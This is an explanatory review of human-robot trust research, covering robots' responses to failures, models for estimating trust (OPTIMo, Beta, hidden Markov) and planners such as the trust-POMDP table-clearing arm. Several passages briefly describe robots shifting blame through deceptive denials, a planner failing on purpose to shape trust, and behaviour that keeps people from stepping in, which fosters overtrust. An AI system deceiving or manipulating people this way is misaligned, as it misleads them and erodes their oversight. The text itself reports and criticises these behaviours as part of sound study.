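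There is nothing wrong with a robot denying fault for a failure if the denial is true. A robot that fails because someone gave it the wrong address is no worse at deliveries than before, and a person who knows the reason should go on trusting it. Mangalindan and colleagues accept truthful denials, but advise against ones that deceive people or shift the blame when the robot is at fault.

The experiment's scoring system shows how a successful repair can leave people worse off. Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered by itself, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 when they drove it. With a success rate of 75%, sending the robot earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half the 30 points for driving it. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to be worth sending. Yet people with high trust sent it on every simple delivery and on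 91% of the complicated ones.

Unless they preferred not to drive, these people overtrusted the robot, and each denial that preserved their trust made them more likely to keep losing points. The long explanation had a similar problem, since it let a robot assure people that a failure wouldn't happen again even though the robots' success rate stayed at 75% throughout.

Denying a failure may also make people uncomfortable, an effect that measuring trust alone would not show. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, reports a laboratory experiment in which a robot responded to its failures with an apology, a denial or compensation. Denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did, whether the failure made the robot look incompetent or dishonest.

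## How can a robot estimate a person's trust?

If the best message after a failure depends on how much a person trusts the robot, the robot needs to estimate that trust before it speaks. It can use its own successes and failures and the person's behavior.

A robot's performance affects how much a person trusts it, so performance helps predict how that trust will change. The person's actions are evidence of their current trust, because trust influences how they act. Some models use only performance, and others use both.

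The earliest model, Lee and Moray's time-series model of trust in a pasteurisation plant, predicts trust only from the machine's performance. Guo and Yang (2020) point out in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming* that the model is linear, so the same fault lowers predicted trust by the same amount whether someone has used the machine twice or two hundred times. Its predictions can also fall below 0 or above 1, the ends of the trust scale, so researchers have to cut them off at those limits.

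### OPTIMo

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek built the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, or OPTIMo, which estimates trust from both the robot's performance and the person's actions. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) tested it on data from 21 roboticists who supervised a simulated drone. The drone steered itself along coastlines, roads and forest paths, and the supervisor could take over with a gamepad at any time. Supervisors pressed buttons during each one-minute session to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rated their trust after each session.

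OPTIMo gives a probability for every level of trust instead of a single number. It works in four steps.

1. Before the first session, every level of trust from 0 to 1 gets the same probability. This starting point is called the prior. Xu chose an even one because people had found it hard to rate a robot they had never used.
2. Every few seconds, the model shifts the probabilities up or down according to how well the robot is performing and whether its performance has just changed. It also spreads them out a little, since a person doesn't react to the same event in exactly the same way each time.
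3. The model then turns to the evidence from the person, such as an intervention, a button press or a rating. For each level of trust, it calculates how likely someone at that level would be to do what this person has just done.
4. It multiplies the probability of each level by that likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These are the starting probabilities for the next few seconds.

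Suppose a robot considers only three levels of trust and gives each a probability of one third. People with low trust step in 60% of the time, people with medium trust 30%, and people with high trust 10%. If the person steps in, the new probabilities are 0.60 for low, 0.30 for medium and 0.10 for high. If the person does not step in, they are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. Stepping in changes the estimate more because it is less common. OPTIMo does the same calculation with about 300 levels.

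When the evidence conflicts, the probabilities can form two peaks. This might happen if the drone kept losing the coastline while an inattentive supervisor kept pressing "trust gained". A model that produced only one number would give an estimate between the peaks, which neither the drone's performance nor the supervisor's feedback supports.

In OPTIMo, the chance that a person intervenes depends on their general tendency to take over, their trust, any recent change in that trust, and whether they had some other reason to steer. In the drone task, for example, supervisors also took over to point the drone at a new target, and the researchers knew when the target changed. A robot in someone's kitchen would often not know whether the person had another reason to take over.

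Xu fitted a separate version of OPTIMo to each person, using their first five sessions, and tested it on their other five. For one supervisor, the model predicted trust ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on the scale from 0 to 1. It also correctly predicted 72% of interventions and 70% of button presses. In the fitted model, three seconds of good flying raised the supervisor's trust by 0.0064, and the first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118.

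These figures show what OPTIMo can do for one person, but they rest on little data. The test included only five ratings, and the model had to learn ten personal settings from five minutes of flying, or about 100 three-second windows. The 72% is also hard to judge without knowing how often this supervisor intervened.

OPTIMo needs those five minutes from every new person because people react differently. Xu had earlier built a model of trust changes from one group of people and tested it on others. Its typical error was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. Xu considered the model only moderately useful and made personal settings a priority in the next one.

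### The Beta model

The model by Guo and Yang uses only the robot's successes and failures, plus occasional ratings from the person. It represents trust with a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. The shape of the distribution depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. We can think of *a* as a tally of good experiences and *b* as a tally of bad ones. The model's estimate of trust is the mean of the distribution:

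trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds *ws* to *a*, and each failure adds *wf* to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the attitude the person starts with. If *ws* and *wf* are equal, the person is just counting how often the robot succeeds. If *wf* is larger, failures count for more than successes.

For example, suppose someone starts with *a* = *b* = 4, and that *ws* = 1 and *wf* = 1.5. The table shows how their trust changes if the robot fails after three successes, and if it fails after twenty.

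| Experience so far | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Three successes | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Three successes, then a failure | 7 | 5.5 | 0.56 |
| Twenty successes | 24 | 4 | 0.86 |
| Twenty successes, then a failure | 24 | 5.5 | 0.81 |

After three successes, the failure costs about 0.08. After twenty, it costs about 0.04, although the person has more trust to lose.

To see why, let *m* be the person's trust before the failure and *n* the total *a* + *b*, so that *a* = *mn*. The failure leaves *a* alone and raises the total to *n* + *wf*. Trust therefore falls from *m* to *mn* / (*n* + *wf*), and the difference is

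drop = *m* · *wf* / (*n* + *wf*)

The drop is larger when trust is high, because *m* is in the numerator, and smaller when the person has a lot of experience, because *n* is in the denominator. In the example, trust is about a third higher after twenty successes than after three, but the total has grown from 11 to 28, so the drop is smaller after twenty.

By the same algebra, a success raises trust by (1 − *m*) · *ws* / (*n* + *ws*). With these weights, a failure after twenty successes lowers trust about nine times as much as another success would raise it. But when trust is below about 0.4, a success raises it more than a failure lowers it. So the Beta model produces a negativity bias only when trust is above that level, even though *wf* is larger than *ws*. Researchers could test this prediction with a robot that people already distrust.

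The model also predicts that if the robot succeeds a fraction *r* of the time, trust approaches *r* · *ws* / (*r* · *ws* + (1 − *r*) · *wf*) after many tasks. For a robot that succeeds 80% of the time, the weights in the example give a trust of 0.73. If we read trust as an estimate of the robot's success rate, this person would continue to undertrust the robot slightly, however long they worked with it.

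One advantage of the model is that it needs very little memory. Guo and colleagues point out that *a* and *b* summarise everything in the history that matters for future trust, so a robot can discard the rest.

### How accurate is the Beta model?

Guo and Yang tested it on 39 people who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' pictures, with help from an automatic detector. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers treated one participant at a time as a newcomer and used the other 38 to work out which values of *a*, *b*, *ws* and *wf* were common. They then adjusted these four values to fit the newcomer's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

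The root-mean-square error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count heavily. Lee and Moray's model had an error of 0.101 on the same data, and OPTIMo had 0.139.

The comparison with OPTIMo isn't fair, because Guo and Yang left out the evidence from people's behaviour so that all three models would use the same information. That evidence is the main reason to use OPTIMo. The result still shows that the Beta model makes better use of a robot's record of successes and failures.

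An error of 0.072 is small enough for a robot to distinguish someone who trusts it a lot from someone who trusts it very little. But in the picture experiment by Yang and colleagues, a single success or failure changed trust by only about 0.01 to 0.05 on the same scale. The model's usual error is larger than that, so a robot couldn't rely on the model to tell whether one failure had lowered trust more than usual.

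The model also depends on people continuing to rate their trust. Its average error was 0.076 with five ratings at the start and 0.068 with forty, so a long training session helps little. The interval between later ratings made more difference. The error was 0.059 when people gave a rating every second trial and 0.085 when they gave one every 25th. It would be useful to compare the model with a rule that repeats the person's last rating until they give another. Most people's trust settles down, so that rule might do quite well, and the Beta model is worth its extra complexity only if it does better.

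Guo and Yang note that their model assumes the robot's ability never changes, which could be a serious problem in practice. Suppose the robot in the example succeeds 50 times and fails 50 times, bringing trust down to 0.41. An engineer then repairs it, and it never fails again. The model predicts that the person's trust will take 262 successes in a row to reach 0.8. Most people would probably notice the repair much sooner, especially if someone told them about it.

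The model also treats every failure as equally bad and updates only after a task is over. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) addresses both limits by updating *a* and *b* at every moment of the task, using a continuous score for how well the robot is doing instead of a single success or failure. An optimisation method produces the score, so designers don't have to write it by hand. The researchers report that this makes the estimates more accurate.

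The Beta model is also limited because it gives one trust value for the whole robot. Guo and colleagues describe a model by Soh and others that instead estimates trust as a function of the task, so a person can trust the same robot more for some tasks than for others.

### Hidden Markov models

Hidden Markov models, like the one fitted to the hospital deliveries, treat trust as having only a few levels, usually "high" and "low". Such a model contains one set of probabilities for what people do at each level and another for how they move between levels. In an input-output hidden Markov model, these probabilities also depend on inputs such as how hard the task is and whether the robot has just failed. The outputs are the person's actions.

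"Markov" means that the next level depends only on the current level and the latest inputs. A person with high trust is therefore just as likely to lose it after two hundred successes as after two. In the Beta model, trust is harder to lose after many successes.

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, fitted such a model to 33 people who each supervised a simulated robot taking objects from grocery shelves over 71 trials. In some trials, the robot asked the person to do the job by remote control, and in the others, the person could let it carry on or step in. When the robot attempted to take an object, it succeeded 97% of the time if the object was easy to reach and 75% of the time if it was behind obstacles.

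The researchers used only people's actions to fit the model, not their ratings. The fitting program starts with a guess at the probabilities and works out when each person's trust was probably high or low. It then uses this to improve the guess, and repeats the process until the probabilities settle. They came out as follows:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
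| Success, easy object | 1.00 | 0 |
| Success, hard object | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Failure, easy object | 0.29 | 0 |
| Failure, hard object | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Request for help, easy object | 1.00 | 0 |
| Request for help, hard object | 1.00 | 0.13 |

In the model, failing at an easy task damages trust most, and succeeding at a hard one restores it most. Both are plausible because people expect a robot to handle easy objects, so they learn little when it does.

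The estimates for low trust are much less certain than those for high trust because people were seldom in the low state. The figure of 0.64 has a margin of error of 0.27. For a request for help with a hard object, the margin is 0.17, larger than the estimate itself, so we can't be confident that asking for help restores trust at all. The 0.12 for a failure with a hard object is probably noise too, since it would be odd for a failure to raise someone's trust.

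A robot using this model can learn more about trust from how people respond when it handles hard objects than easy ones. With hard objects, people let the robot carry on 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. With easy objects, they did so 100% and 97% of the time. The model starts with an 82% chance that trust is high. If a person steps in on a hard object, Bayes' rule cuts this to 32%. If they let the robot take an easy one, the estimate stays at 82%, because people nearly always do so whether their trust is high or low. A robot that attempts only easy tasks may therefore learn very little about whether people trust it.

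### Is the hidden state really trust?

Researchers choose what to call the hidden levels in a hidden Markov model. They fit two levels that explain why people sometimes rely on the robot and sometimes don't, then call the level with more reliance "high trust". The two levels could also reflect boredom, self-confidence or a preference for using the joystick. "People rely on the robot more when trust is high" isn't really a finding of such a model, since it is close to how the researchers define high trust.

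Mangalindan and colleagues therefore compared the model's estimates with ratings that people gave each time the robot finished a shelf. The model's typical probability of high trust rose with the rating, which is good evidence that the hidden state is related to trust. The evidence is weaker for low trust, because nobody gave a rating below 3 on the 0-to-10 scale and the estimates varied a lot at middling ratings.

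In the hospital-delivery experiment, where the model's inputs also included the robot's messages after a failure, Mangalindan and colleagues again found that estimates and ratings rose together. But one result suggests that the model's hidden state reflected more than trust. When people with high trust chose to drive the robot themselves, the model gave an 86% chance that their trust would then be low, although the robot hadn't failed or acted on its own. The researchers interpret this as people losing more trust after choosing manual control. A simpler explanation is that people who drive once tend to drive again, out of habit or because they prefer it. In the model, only trust can account for repeated manual driving, so habit or preference would appear as a loss of trust.

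In both experiments, the ratings came from the same people whose actions had shaped the model, so the comparisons don't show how well it would estimate a new person's trust. The shelf model later guided a robot that worked with 18 new people, and the team scored better than with a robot that ignored trust. This is encouraging, but the better score doesn't show how accurate the trust estimates were.

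With these models, a new person doesn't have to rate anything or sit through a training session, because the researchers pool everybody's data and the robot starts with the same probabilities for each newcomer. But the robot then predicts that everyone will react in the same way. If someone is one of Chung and Yang's disbelievers, the robot will keep predicting that its successes will raise their trust. A sensible compromise would be to start with pooled probabilities and adjust them to the individual, as Guo and Yang do with their four values.

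### A hundred and one models

Researchers have built many other models. In a review of 101 papers, Vinanzi and colleagues count 54 deterministic models, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same trust score. Most of these are weighted sums of things like success rate and speed. Another 28 are probabilistic, like OPTIMo and hidden Markov models. Of the rest, 8 use machine learning, 2 use game theory, and 9 combine several methods.

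About half of the 101 models estimate only a person's trust in a robot. Most of the others estimate how much the robot should trust a person or another robot, and ten cover trust in both directions.

Researchers tested 55 of the models only in simulation. A simulation can involve real people, as the drone task did, so this isn't always a weakness. But in some papers the researchers chose numbers for a robot's reliability or openness by hand and calculated a trust score from them with a formula. This can show that the formula works as intended, but not that anyone's trust behaves that way.

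The models are also hard to compare, because the field has no shared datasets or baselines. Most researchers compare a robot that uses their model with the same robot without it, on a task of their own. Few papers compare a model with other published ones. Vinanzi and colleagues found only two, though they missed the paper by Guo and Yang, which is among the 101. OPTIMo beat earlier models on Xu's data, and the Beta model beat a reduced version of OPTIMo on different data. To find out which is better, someone would have to test the full versions of both on the same people.

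A more basic problem is that about a quarter of the papers use the model's own trust score to judge the results. Suppose a designer gives a robot a Beta model and programs it to attempt only tasks it is sure to complete. The trust score will rise after every task, because the formula adds *ws* to *a* each time, even if the person watching thinks the robot is useless and trusts it less every day. The designer could report increased trust without having learned anything about the person.

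According to Vinanzi and colleagues, this happens mainly when the model represents the robot's trust in a person. There is then no human attitude to measure, although researchers could still check whether the people the robot trusted were reliable. When the model estimates a person's trust, researchers more often use questionnaires. A convincing test would use ratings from people whose data were not used to fit the model, and also check whether the estimates predicted when those people intervened.

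## How does a robot plan with an estimate of trust?

An estimate of trust is useful to a robot only if it changes what the robot does next. In the table-clearing study, Chen and colleagues built a planner that uses one to decide which object the arm should pick up, and tested it on people.

### Planning when part of the situation is hidden

Robot planners often describe a task as a Markov decision process. Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, list its parts: the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward in each state. A discount factor makes later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones. The best policy earns the most reward on average over the whole task, so the robot may accept a small reward now to reach a state where it can earn more.

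This assumes that the robot knows which state it is in. A robot arm can see which objects are still on the table, but it can't see how much a person trusts it. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) allows for hidden states. The robot gets observations that depend on the hidden state, and it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. Its policy then chooses an action for each belief. For example, the robot might take the glass if there is at least an 80% chance that trust is 6 or 7.

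In a POMDP, an action can be worth taking both for the points it earns and for revealing or changing the person's trust, so that later actions earn more. Chen and colleagues call the first exploitation and the second exploration. Picking up a bottle earns some points and also reveals or changes the person's trust a little.

Finding the exact best policy is impractical for most POMDPs, so researchers use approximate methods. Chen and colleagues used the program SARSOP, which works out in advance what to do for every belief the robot might reach. Their task has only 2⁵ × 7 = 224 states, because each of five objects is either on the table or gone, and trust has seven levels. They estimate that SARSOP could handle about nine objects. For larger tasks, they suggest methods that plan only from the robot's current belief and replan after each action.

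### The table and the points

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The arm reaches for one object at a time. The person sees which object it is reaching for, then either lets it carry on or steps in and moves the object themselves. This continues until the table is clear. The team scores as follows:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
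| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the robot's successes earn points, even though the object ends up on the tray whether the robot or the person moves it. Chen and colleagues assumed that a success by the robot is always better because it saves the person effort. The score therefore measures how much of the work the robot did without dropping anything, which isn't quite the same as how well the team cleared the table.

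### Two models of the person

The planner, which Chen and colleagues call the trust-POMDP, needs to predict how a person's trust will change after each outcome and how likely the person is to step in. They estimated both from data on 222 people recruited online. Participants watched a video of the arm reaching for an object, chose whether to step in, and saw the result. They then answered Muir's four questions, which the researchers averaged into a trust score from 1 to 7. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other.

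The model of trust dynamics is a straight line with some random variation:

new trust = *α* × old trust + *β*

Each combination of object and outcome has its own *α* and *β*. Suppose *α* is 0.8 and *β* is 1.4 when the robot succeeds with a bottle. A trust level of 3 would rise to 3.8 on average, while a level of 6 would rise only to 6.2.

In the fitted lines, successes generally raised trust, most when it was low, and failures lowered it, most when it was high. When the person stepped in, trust stayed the same or fell slightly. The Beta model makes similar predictions, except that each event matters less as experience builds up. With the fitted lines, a tenth success has the same effect as a first if trust is at the same level.

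The trust-behaviour model first converts the person's trust into *b*, how likely they think the robot is to succeed with the object it is reaching for. The conversion differs for each object, so the same trust score might mean 95% for a bottle and 60% for the glass. The model then converts *b* into the probability that the person will let the robot carry on.

### The wine glass decision

Letting the robot take the glass is worth 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*) points on average, or 12*b* − 9, which is why the threshold for relying on it is 0.75. Someone who calculated perfectly would always step in below that figure and never above it. People are less consistent, so the model uses a smooth curve, the logistic function:

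chance of letting the robot carry on = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(12*b* − 9))

At *b* = 0.6 the person expects to lose 1.8 points, and the curve gives a 14% chance that they let the robot carry on. The chance rises to 50% at *b* = 0.75 and 86% at *b* = 0.9. The same calculation works for the other objects, with an expected gain of *b* points for a bottle and 6*b* − 4 for the can.

| Chance the person gives the robot (*b*) | Lets it take a bottle | Lets it take the can | Lets it take the glass |
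|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 62% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 71% | 80% | 86% |

The person's confidence hardly matters for a bottle and matters a great deal for the glass, because much more is at stake.

The bottle column also shows a weakness in the formula. By this formula, even someone certain that the robot will succeed (*b* = 1) would stop it from taking a bottle 27% of the time, and someone at 0.9 would stop it more often at a bottle than at the glass. This can't be how people behave, because they have no reason to stop a robot they are confident in from doing the safest job on the table. The problem is that the curve depends on the number of points at stake, so any decision over a single point comes out close to a coin toss. Adding a number for how sensitive people are to points would help fix this.

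### Why the robot begins with bottles

If the arm never fails, the robot's expected score for the glass is 3 points multiplied by the chance that the person lets it carry on. That comes to 0.43 points when *b* is 0.6 and 2.57 when *b* is 0.9. The robot has to attempt the glass at some point, so it should try when the person's confidence is highest.

A smaller version of the task shows how the planner compares the options. Suppose only one bottle and the glass remain. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the person gives the robot the same chance with both objects. This chance starts at 0.6, rises to 0.7 if the person watches the robot succeed, and does not change if they step in.

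1. If the robot starts with the glass, it has a 14% chance of being allowed to take it, worth 0.43 points on average. The bottle then adds about 0.65, for a total of 1.07.
2. If the robot starts with the bottle, that earns 0.65 points on average. There is a 65% chance that the person allows it and becomes more confident, and the chance that they then allow the glass is 35%. Otherwise it is still 14%. The glass is therefore worth 0.84 points on average, and the total is 1.48.

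The bottle is worth less than the glass, but going for it first nearly doubles the reward the robot can expect from the glass. If the robot goes for three bottles first, the person's confidence could rise from 0.6 to 0.9 at this rate, and the chance that they let the robot take the glass would rise from 14% to 86%.

The full planner does the same calculation with seven levels of trust and a belief about which one is correct. After each attempt, it updates that belief based on what the person did and whether the robot succeeded, much as OPTIMo does. In the run Chen and colleagues illustrate, the robot takes the three bottles, then the can, and attempts the glass last.

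The robot builds trust first because the points and the two learned models lead to that order, not because anyone programmed it to. A different robot would therefore get a different plan. In simulations of an arm that usually drops the glass, the planner has the arm reach for the glass at the start, while people are still wary enough to stop it. If the arm can fail on purpose, the planner may instead have it do so with bottles.

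### How much does trust improve the predictions?

The plan makes sense only if trust helps predict when people step in. To check this, Chen and colleagues fitted a second model in which the person's confidence in the robot differs between objects but never changes. They compared the two models by log-likelihood, which is higher when a model assigns a higher probability to the choices people made. The model with trust scored −153.37 and the model without it −156.40.

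This is a small improvement. *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), an earlier account of the study, reports the same two figures but used only the 76 people from the round in which the robot always succeeded. The figures are therefore probably based on the 380 choices those people made in total. If so, the model with trust gave a typical choice a probability of 66.8%, compared with 66.3% for the model without trust.

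The model with trust also has more freedom to fit the data, because it uses at least two parameters for each object where the other model uses one. In total, it has at least three extra parameters. Akaike's criterion, a common way to compare models of different sizes, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter, which cancels almost all of the 3.03-unit gain.

Chen and colleagues attribute the poor fit of both models to large differences between people, but still conclude that trust improves the predictions. The observed choices support a weaker conclusion, since people whose trust was at the top of the scale stopped the robot at the glass much less often. But the figures don't show that knowing a particular person's trust would let a robot predict their next choice much better.

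### The online and laboratory tests

A planner can be useful even if its predictions are rough, so the researchers tested whether teams scored higher when the robot used it. In both tests, the arm always succeeded, but the participants didn't know it would. The comparison robot used the model in which people's confidence never changes. It took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass, then the can, then the bottles.

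The online test had 201 participants, 101 with the trust-aware robot and 100 with the other. They watched videos and made choices as in the data collection. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher (*p* = 0.006), by 0.4 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, about 66% of the teams with the trust-aware robot would beat the other group's average score. People stopped the trust-aware robot 54% less often at the can and 31% less often at the glass.

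In the laboratory, 20 people from the researchers' university worked with a real arm, ten with each robot. They could press a button to stop it and then move the object themselves. The trust-aware robot's teams again scored more (*p* = 0.004), by 1.5 standard deviations. Nobody stopped that robot at the can, and people stopped it at the glass 71% less often than the comparison robot. With ten people in each group, a 71% reduction must mean that seven people stopped the comparison robot and two stopped the trust-aware one. Each glass is worth 3 points, so this difference adds an average of 1.5 points per team, out of a possible 8.

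Chen and colleagues attribute the larger effect in the laboratory partly to the real robot and partly to online participants not paying full attention. Both explanations are plausible, because the online participants received $1 for completing the task and no real glass could break in front of them. But ten people per group is also too few to measure the size of an effect precisely. A rough 95% interval for the laboratory difference runs from 0.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, so the true advantage might be only slightly larger than the one online.

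The scores and the intervention rates are not separate evidence. When a robot never fails, a team loses points only when the person steps in, so the score is just the total value of the objects people let the robot take. The tests show that the trust-aware robot got people to let it do more of the valuable work.

### Higher scores without higher trust

Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in average trust between the group with the trust-aware robot and the other group. Trust rose in both groups as people watched the robot succeed.

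It makes sense that people trusted the two robots about equally by the end, since both were equally capable and people saw each of them handle several objects without a mistake. But people's trust differed at the moment the arm reached for the glass. The comparison robot reached for it before people had seen it handle anything, while the other did so after they had watched it clear most of the table. Someone who measured trust only at the end might have concluded that planning around trust made no difference.

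Another explanation the researchers offer is that early successes raise trust more than late ones. People who did let the comparison robot take the glass at the start may have been especially impressed, which could have made up for the more frequent interventions.

Chen and colleagues tested this idea by fitting a new model to the laboratory data, with one set of parameters for the first two attempts and another for the last three. Early successes did have larger effects, and a plan based on this model attempts the can second instead of fourth. But in the laboratory, the comparison robot always attempted the can and glass early, while the trust-aware robot left them until late. Any difference between early and late successes with these objects could therefore partly reflect differences between the two groups of ten people. The new plan has only been calculated and still needs its own test.

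### Was it the estimate or the order?

The trust-aware robot estimated trust and left the glass until last, while the comparison robot did neither. The experiments can't separate the effects of these two differences, because no robot took the objects in a fixed order from safest to riskiest without estimating trust.

A fixed order might well have worked just as well. The robot's estimate could change its plan only if people gave it different evidence, and bottles provide very little. Under the model's formula, the chance that someone lets the robot take a bottle is 50% if they have no confidence in it and 73% if they have complete confidence. Someone with complete confidence is therefore only about three times as likely to let it take all three bottles as someone with none. By the time the robot reached for the can, its estimate must have depended largely on its starting belief and the average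 effect of its own successes, which were the same for everyone who had let it carry on.

There was also little to gain from adapting. Someone who trusted the robot from the start would have let it take the glass at any time, so leaving the glass until last reduced the team's reward only through the discount factor. An estimate of trust would be more useful if the robot had time for only three objects. With a trusting person, it could then take the glass, the can and a bottle for 6 points, but with a wary person it might do better to start with bottles. Comparing it with a fixed-order robot under that limit would show what the estimate adds.

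The comparison robot was also a weak baseline. Chen and colleagues call it "myopic", but it also planned for the whole task. It assumed that people's trust never changes, and under that assumption every order earns the same number of points before discounting. With a discount of only 1% per step, starting with the most valuable objects would be worth about 0.1 points more than leaving them until last, if the robot completed everything. That difference was enough to make it start with the glass, which is the worst object to start with when people are wary of the robot.

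The results are consistent with trust being the reason the order reduced interventions, but there could be other reasons. People who have let a robot take four objects may let it take the fifth out of habit, or because they want to finish. Participants also answered four questions about trust after every object, which may have made them think about trust more than they otherwise would have.

The robot estimated trust only from its own performance and what people did, without using their questionnaire answers. This is a strength of the design, because a robot outside the laboratory would have to do the same. The researchers collected the answers anyway, so they could have checked the robot's estimates against them for each person. We would have learned more about the estimate from that check than from the scores.

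These tests also provide no evidence about overtrust, because the arm never failed. Every intervention was a mistake in hindsight, so any method that discouraged people from stepping in would have raised the score. Discouraging them could be harmful if the robot sometimes broke things.

### Is one number enough?

The planner represents the person's trust as a single number, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. They also set the points by hand, use one model for everybody, and assume that the robot's abilities stay the same.

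*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) tested whether overall trust is enough to predict what people do. In an online game, participants decided whether to let a simulated drone choose where to go or spend points to steer it themselves. They first watched it search for targets, then made the same kind of decision about mapping and firefighting. Half of the 400 participants believed they were working with a robot, and the rest believed another player was choosing where the drone went.

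Among people who thought the drone was a robot, overall trust alone predicted their decisions much worse than a model that also included how capable they thought it was and what they thought it was trying to do. The difference was 82 points on the Akaike information criterion, where 10 is already large. When people thought the drone preferred risky options, those who shared that preference handed over control more often, and cautious people did so less often.

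This is a smaller problem for clearing a table than for flying a drone, since the arm and the person share one score and the person has little reason to wonder about the arm's motives. The trust-POMDP also allows the same level of trust to mean different things for different objects. But it can't represent someone who sees the arm clear three bottles and concludes that it is excellent with bottles, but concludes nothing about glasses. With that person, the robot would raise its estimate of trust after each bottle, and the person would still stop it when it reached for a glass.

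Lee and colleagues have the robot track what the person believes about each of its abilities, rather than a single number for trust. The robot counts the successes and failures of each action to estimate how likely the person thinks that action is to succeed. A plan scores higher if it moves those beliefs closer to the truth. For example, if the robot can't pick up an object, it can hover over it to show this, so people can learn its limits without watching it drop things.

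Other researchers have applied the original structure to other tasks. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses the same pair of models and the same 1-to-7 scale to plan a robot's route when a person may take over after an incident. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) considers a robot that must repeatedly merge into a person's lane. The robot's planner switches between protecting the person's trust and influencing them to give way, based on the hypothesis that people can easily exploit a robot that only protects trust.

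## What have later experiments with trust-adaptive robots found?

The table-clearing tests compared the trust-aware arm with a weak alternative that reached for the wine glass first. Some later experiments have used stronger comparisons and have also changed other parts of the robot's behavior, such as when it asks for help, which route it takes and how much information it shows.

### When to ask for help

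Mangalindan and colleagues built a shelf-clearing robot that can ask its supervisor to pick up an object for it. The robot and supervisor share a score, earning 3 points when the robot collects an object by itself, 1 when it asks for help, 0 when the supervisor steps in without being asked, and −4 when the robot fails.

The robot nearly always succeeds with easy objects, so it has little reason to ask for help with them. With a hard object, it earns an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points if the person lets it try. Trying is therefore better than asking only if the person is more than 80% likely to let it carry on, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

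In the fitted model, that chance is 94% when trust is high and 43% when it is low. If the robot estimates the probability of high trust as *b*, it predicts that people will let it carry on with probability 0.43 + 0.51*b*, which reaches 80% when *b* is about 0.73. The researchers' planner, which looks ahead over the whole task, arrived at the same threshold. Under its policy, the robot asks for help with a hard object unless *b* is above 0.73, and never asks for help with an easy one.

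Judging by the researchers' figures, the robot seems to ask for help when trust is low because the person would probably stop it anyway, and asking earns a point while an interruption earns nothing. The researchers say instead that it asks in order to build trust. But in their model, trying a hard object turns low trust into high trust about 29% of the time, even allowing for interruptions, compared with 13% for asking for help. Both figures are very uncertain, but they give no reason to think that asking builds trust better.

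The policy is also simple in practice. The formula for updating *b* treats an interruption as a failure. After a failure with a hard object, the robot asks for help with roughly the next two to four hard objects, then tries again. After a failure with an easy object, it asks for help with the next seven or eight hard ones. A designer could program this rule without mentioning trust, although its numbers come from the trust model.

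### A stronger comparison

Mangalindan and colleagues tested the policy on 20 new people and left out two who had not paid attention. Everyone worked with the trust-aware robot and a comparison robot, in random order, for 40 objects each.

The comparison robot used the best policy that ignores trust. Its designers knew which objects were hard, how often the robot succeeded with them, and that people in the first experiment had stopped it on 18% of them. On those figures, trying a hard object is worth 0.82 × 1.25 = 1.02 points and asking is worth 1, so the robot never asked. This is a stronger comparison than a short-sighted robot, because it allows for people stepping in and picks the action with the higher average score. Its only disadvantage is that it can't detect when a person has become more likely than usual to stop it.

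The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the comparison robot (*p* = 0.0007). A gap this large is hard to explain with the model. Under the model, a robot that never asks for help should average about 76 points, and no policy could average more than about 81, the expected score if nobody ever stopped the robot. Luck may account for some of the gap, since chance failures could easily move one person's score by 15 points. People may also have stopped the comparison robot more than 18% of the time. That figure came from an experiment in which the robot asked for help with a third of the hard objects, and people may be less patient with a robot that never asks.

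The two options were also nearly tied, at 1.02 points and 1. If people had stopped the robot slightly more often in the first experiment, the best policy that ignores trust would have been to ask for help with every hard object. Part of the gain may therefore come from asking for help at all rather than from choosing when to ask.

In an earlier version of the study, *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava made the opposite comparison. They fitted the model to nine people and tested the policy on five. The points and success rates were slightly different, and the best policy that ignored trust was to ask for help with every hard object. The median score was 57 with the trust-aware robot and 51 with the robot that always asked. The always-asking robot could not score higher than 51, so the trust-aware robot did well, but five people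 is a very small sample and the researchers reported no significance test. They also noticed that some participants lost trust easily and often stepped in even on easy objects. These people scored poorly with both robots because the model described an average person.

A robot that sometimes asked for help did better than one that never asked in one study, and better than one that always asked in the other. Neither study included a robot that followed a fixed rule for when to ask, such as asking for help with the next three hard objects after each failure. That comparison would show whether estimating trust improves the results.

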